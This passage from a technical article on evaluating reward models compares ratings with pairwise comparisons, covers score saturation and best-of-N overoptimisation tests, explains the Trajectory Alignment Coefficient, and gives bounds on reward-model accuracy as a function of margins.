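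It is less clear that the format caused the disagreement. Pairs with opposite winners had smaller rating gaps (1.28 levels on average, against 1.58 where the winners agreed), as we would expect if noise were responsible. To separate the two causes, we would need to know how often two groups of people disagree when both use the same format. In a further test that comes close to this, people rated both answers side by side, and the order matched the order from separate ratings in only 42% of 500 pairs. So two sets of ratings can disagree as much as ratings and comparisons do.

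Bansal and colleagues think that people attend to different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them, and their examples make this plausible. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. Raters gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2, mainly because the second broke more rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring".

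In the second half of the study, the team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked one. Judges then decided whether each pick beat an answer from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's pick 39.2%, and the comparison model's pick 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model improved on a random answer by 5.0 points and the comparison model by 4.3.

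The table shows how far the policy based on comparisons was ahead, in percentage points, in this experiment and three variants.

| Experiment | Lead when judges compare | Lead when judges rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, human judges | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best of 64, another type of reward model, GPT-3.5 judges | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings turned into comparisons before training | +2.3 | −4.0 |
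| Alpaca fine-tuned on the picks, GPT-3.5 judges | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In all four rows, evaluation in each format favoured the policy trained on that format. Both reward models in the third row used the same loss, so the difference there must come from the judgements. But leads of two or three points are within sampling error, and human raters hardly distinguished the two policies. The clearest reversals come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also supplied the training data, so its quirks could have affected both the training and the evaluation.

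Later data suggest that the conflict between ratings and comparisons can be much smaller. In the 2024 HelpSteer2 data, ratings and graded comparisons matched closely, though the same annotators gave both, one right after the other. But in Bansal and colleagues' study, the ratings and comparisons from GPT-4, a newer judge, still disagreed for 50% of pairs.

A developer who trained on ratings should therefore test with comparisons made by different people. If the new policy wins in both formats, the choice of format matters little. If it wins only in ratings, reading the raters' explanations for a few dozen pairs on which the two formats disagree may show which quality raters emphasise in each format.

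### The top of the scale

Optimisation produces answers that the reward model scores highly, and ratings give the least information about these answers because the scale saturates. Suppose two chatbots give answers of quality 6.0 and 6.5 on a five-level scale whose last cut point is 4.5. With noise of 0.65 levels, 99.0% of the first chatbot's answers and 99.9% of the second's get the top rating. In 200 ratings of each, we would expect about two lower ratings for the first chatbot and none for the second, which is too small a difference to show which is better. If people compare the answers directly with the same noise, they will prefer the better one 71% of the time, and 200 comparisons are more than enough to detect that preference.

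The reward model's errors are also concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. An answer can get a very high score because it is good or because of an error in the model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites earlier work in which picking the highest-scoring of too many answers made the output worse.

To test for this, a developer can use the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers to a prompt and the best of another 64, then have people compare the two picks without knowing which is which. The best of 64 will have the higher predicted reward in about 80% of cases. If people prefer it less than half the time, the extra selection is exploiting errors in the reward model. Under the assumptions used for the ceiling within prompts, people would prefer the best of 64 about 64% of the time if the reward model were perfect. A result near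 50% therefore means the model no longer separates good answers from very good ones. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 points.

Bansal and colleagues tested only the best of 64 candidates against a random answer. Their result shows that selection helped overall, but choosing from fewer candidates might have worked as well or better.

These comparisons have to be new, because old ones contain few answers that are as good, or look as good, as those the optimised system now produces. If the learned reward fails the test, the developer can use the same comparisons in the next round of training, as long as they collect others for the next test.

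### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Researchers in robot learning have a measure of how well a reward function's ranking matches a person's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where a trajectory is one run of an agent's behaviour. A person first ranks some runs or compares them in pairs. The developer adds up the reward in each run, with later rewards discounted, and checks which run in each pair has the higher total. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of rank agreement:

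$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order under the reward and the person's judgement, and $Q$ is the number in opposite order. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

In the paper's example, a self-driving car gets a total reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, has an average reward of 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the gamble it would have been 1. Including gambles tests the size of rewards as well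 as their order. In this example, the reward for a crash would have to be below −90 to rank the gamble below staying parked.

The coefficient doesn't require a known true reward, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change it. But ties lower it. If the person's judgements come from error-free ratings on five equally used levels, a reward model that orders every item correctly scores only $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, because it separates items that the ratings leave tied.

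The choice of runs also matters, because checking only similar runs may miss faults that others would reveal. Muslimani and colleagues therefore used runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid world, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200.

They also asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The practitioners chose the one that trained better agents in 65% of cases without the coefficient and in 93% with it. But the ranking behind the coefficient came from the same score that defined a better agent, so seeing the coefficient partly revealed the right choice. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead took the ranking from human comparisons of simulated Moon landings. Six practitioners who saw the coefficient while tuning a reward function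 averaged a landing rate of 63%, against 20% for five who did not. This is weak evidence, because the standard errors were about 20 points and the one-sided $p$ was 0.042.

Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training loss. A developer who trains with that loss needs a different measure for the final check, or at least new comparisons.

A higher coefficient doesn't guarantee better behaviour. In a simulated running task, Kharyal and colleagues' method R4 had a lower coefficient than the comparison method PEBBLE (0.60 against 0.88), but the robot trained with R4 finished with a higher return (748 against 464). One explanation is that the researchers calculated the coefficients on runs from training, which probably differed between the methods. A robot that learns to run well early produces many similar runs, which are hard to rank. Scoring all the reward models on the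 same runs would make the comparison fairer.

### Why accuracy depends on the pairs

The same reward model can score 66% on one test set and nearly 100% on another. Suppose its errors in predicting the reward gap between two items are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. It will order 66% of pairs correctly if their true gap is 0.2, 84% if the gap is 0.5, and almost all if the gap is 2. Pukdee and colleagues call this gap the margin, and in 2026 they showed that accuracy depends on the margins and on how well the training comparisons connect the items, which they measure with a number $\lambda$.

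For any two reward functions that the model could represent, we can compute the mean squared difference between their predicted gaps, first on the training pairs and then on the test pairs. $\lambda$ is the smallest ratio of the training value to the test value over all choices of the two functions. If $\lambda$ is near zero, two rewards can agree on all the training pairs and still disagree about the test pairs.

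The link to accuracy takes three steps. The model can misorder a pair only if its error in the gap is at least as large as the margin. For any threshold $t$, a misordered pair therefore has either a margin below $t$ or an error of at least $t$. The share of errors that large is at most the mean squared error on the test pairs divided by $t^2$, and the mean squared error on the test pairs is at most the one on the training pairs, $E$, divided by $\lambda$. Together,

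$$\text{share misordered} \;\le\; P\big(\text{margin} < t\big) + \frac{E}{\lambda\,t^2}.$$

If $E = 0.01$, $t = 0.5$, and 10% of test pairs have a margin below $t$, the model misorders at most 14% of the pairs when $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 50%, which doesn't guarantee that the model does better than random guessing. These limits are worst cases, and real accuracy will usually be better.

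Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off with data in which the best of $N$ answers is compared with another answer. A larger $N$ widens the margins, but middling answers are then rarely compared with each other. On synthetic data, a large $N$ was more accurate with few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, $N = 2$ was more accurate than $N = 8$ by up to ten points. On real prompts, with an existing reward model as the judge, 2,048 comparisons with $N = 16$ worked as well as 8,192 with $N = 2$. With more data, small values of $N$ matched the large ones but never did better, perhaps because the test pairs there depended less on middling answers.

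A developer should report accuracy separately for pairs with small and large gaps in quality, and test on pairs like those the reward will have to order, such as the leading candidates from one system. When too few training comparisons link different groups of items, accuracy is good within groups but poor between them. This can happen, for example, if short answers were compared only with short answers and long ones only with long ones. Ratings put both groups on one scale, provided that the raters' severity can be compared.
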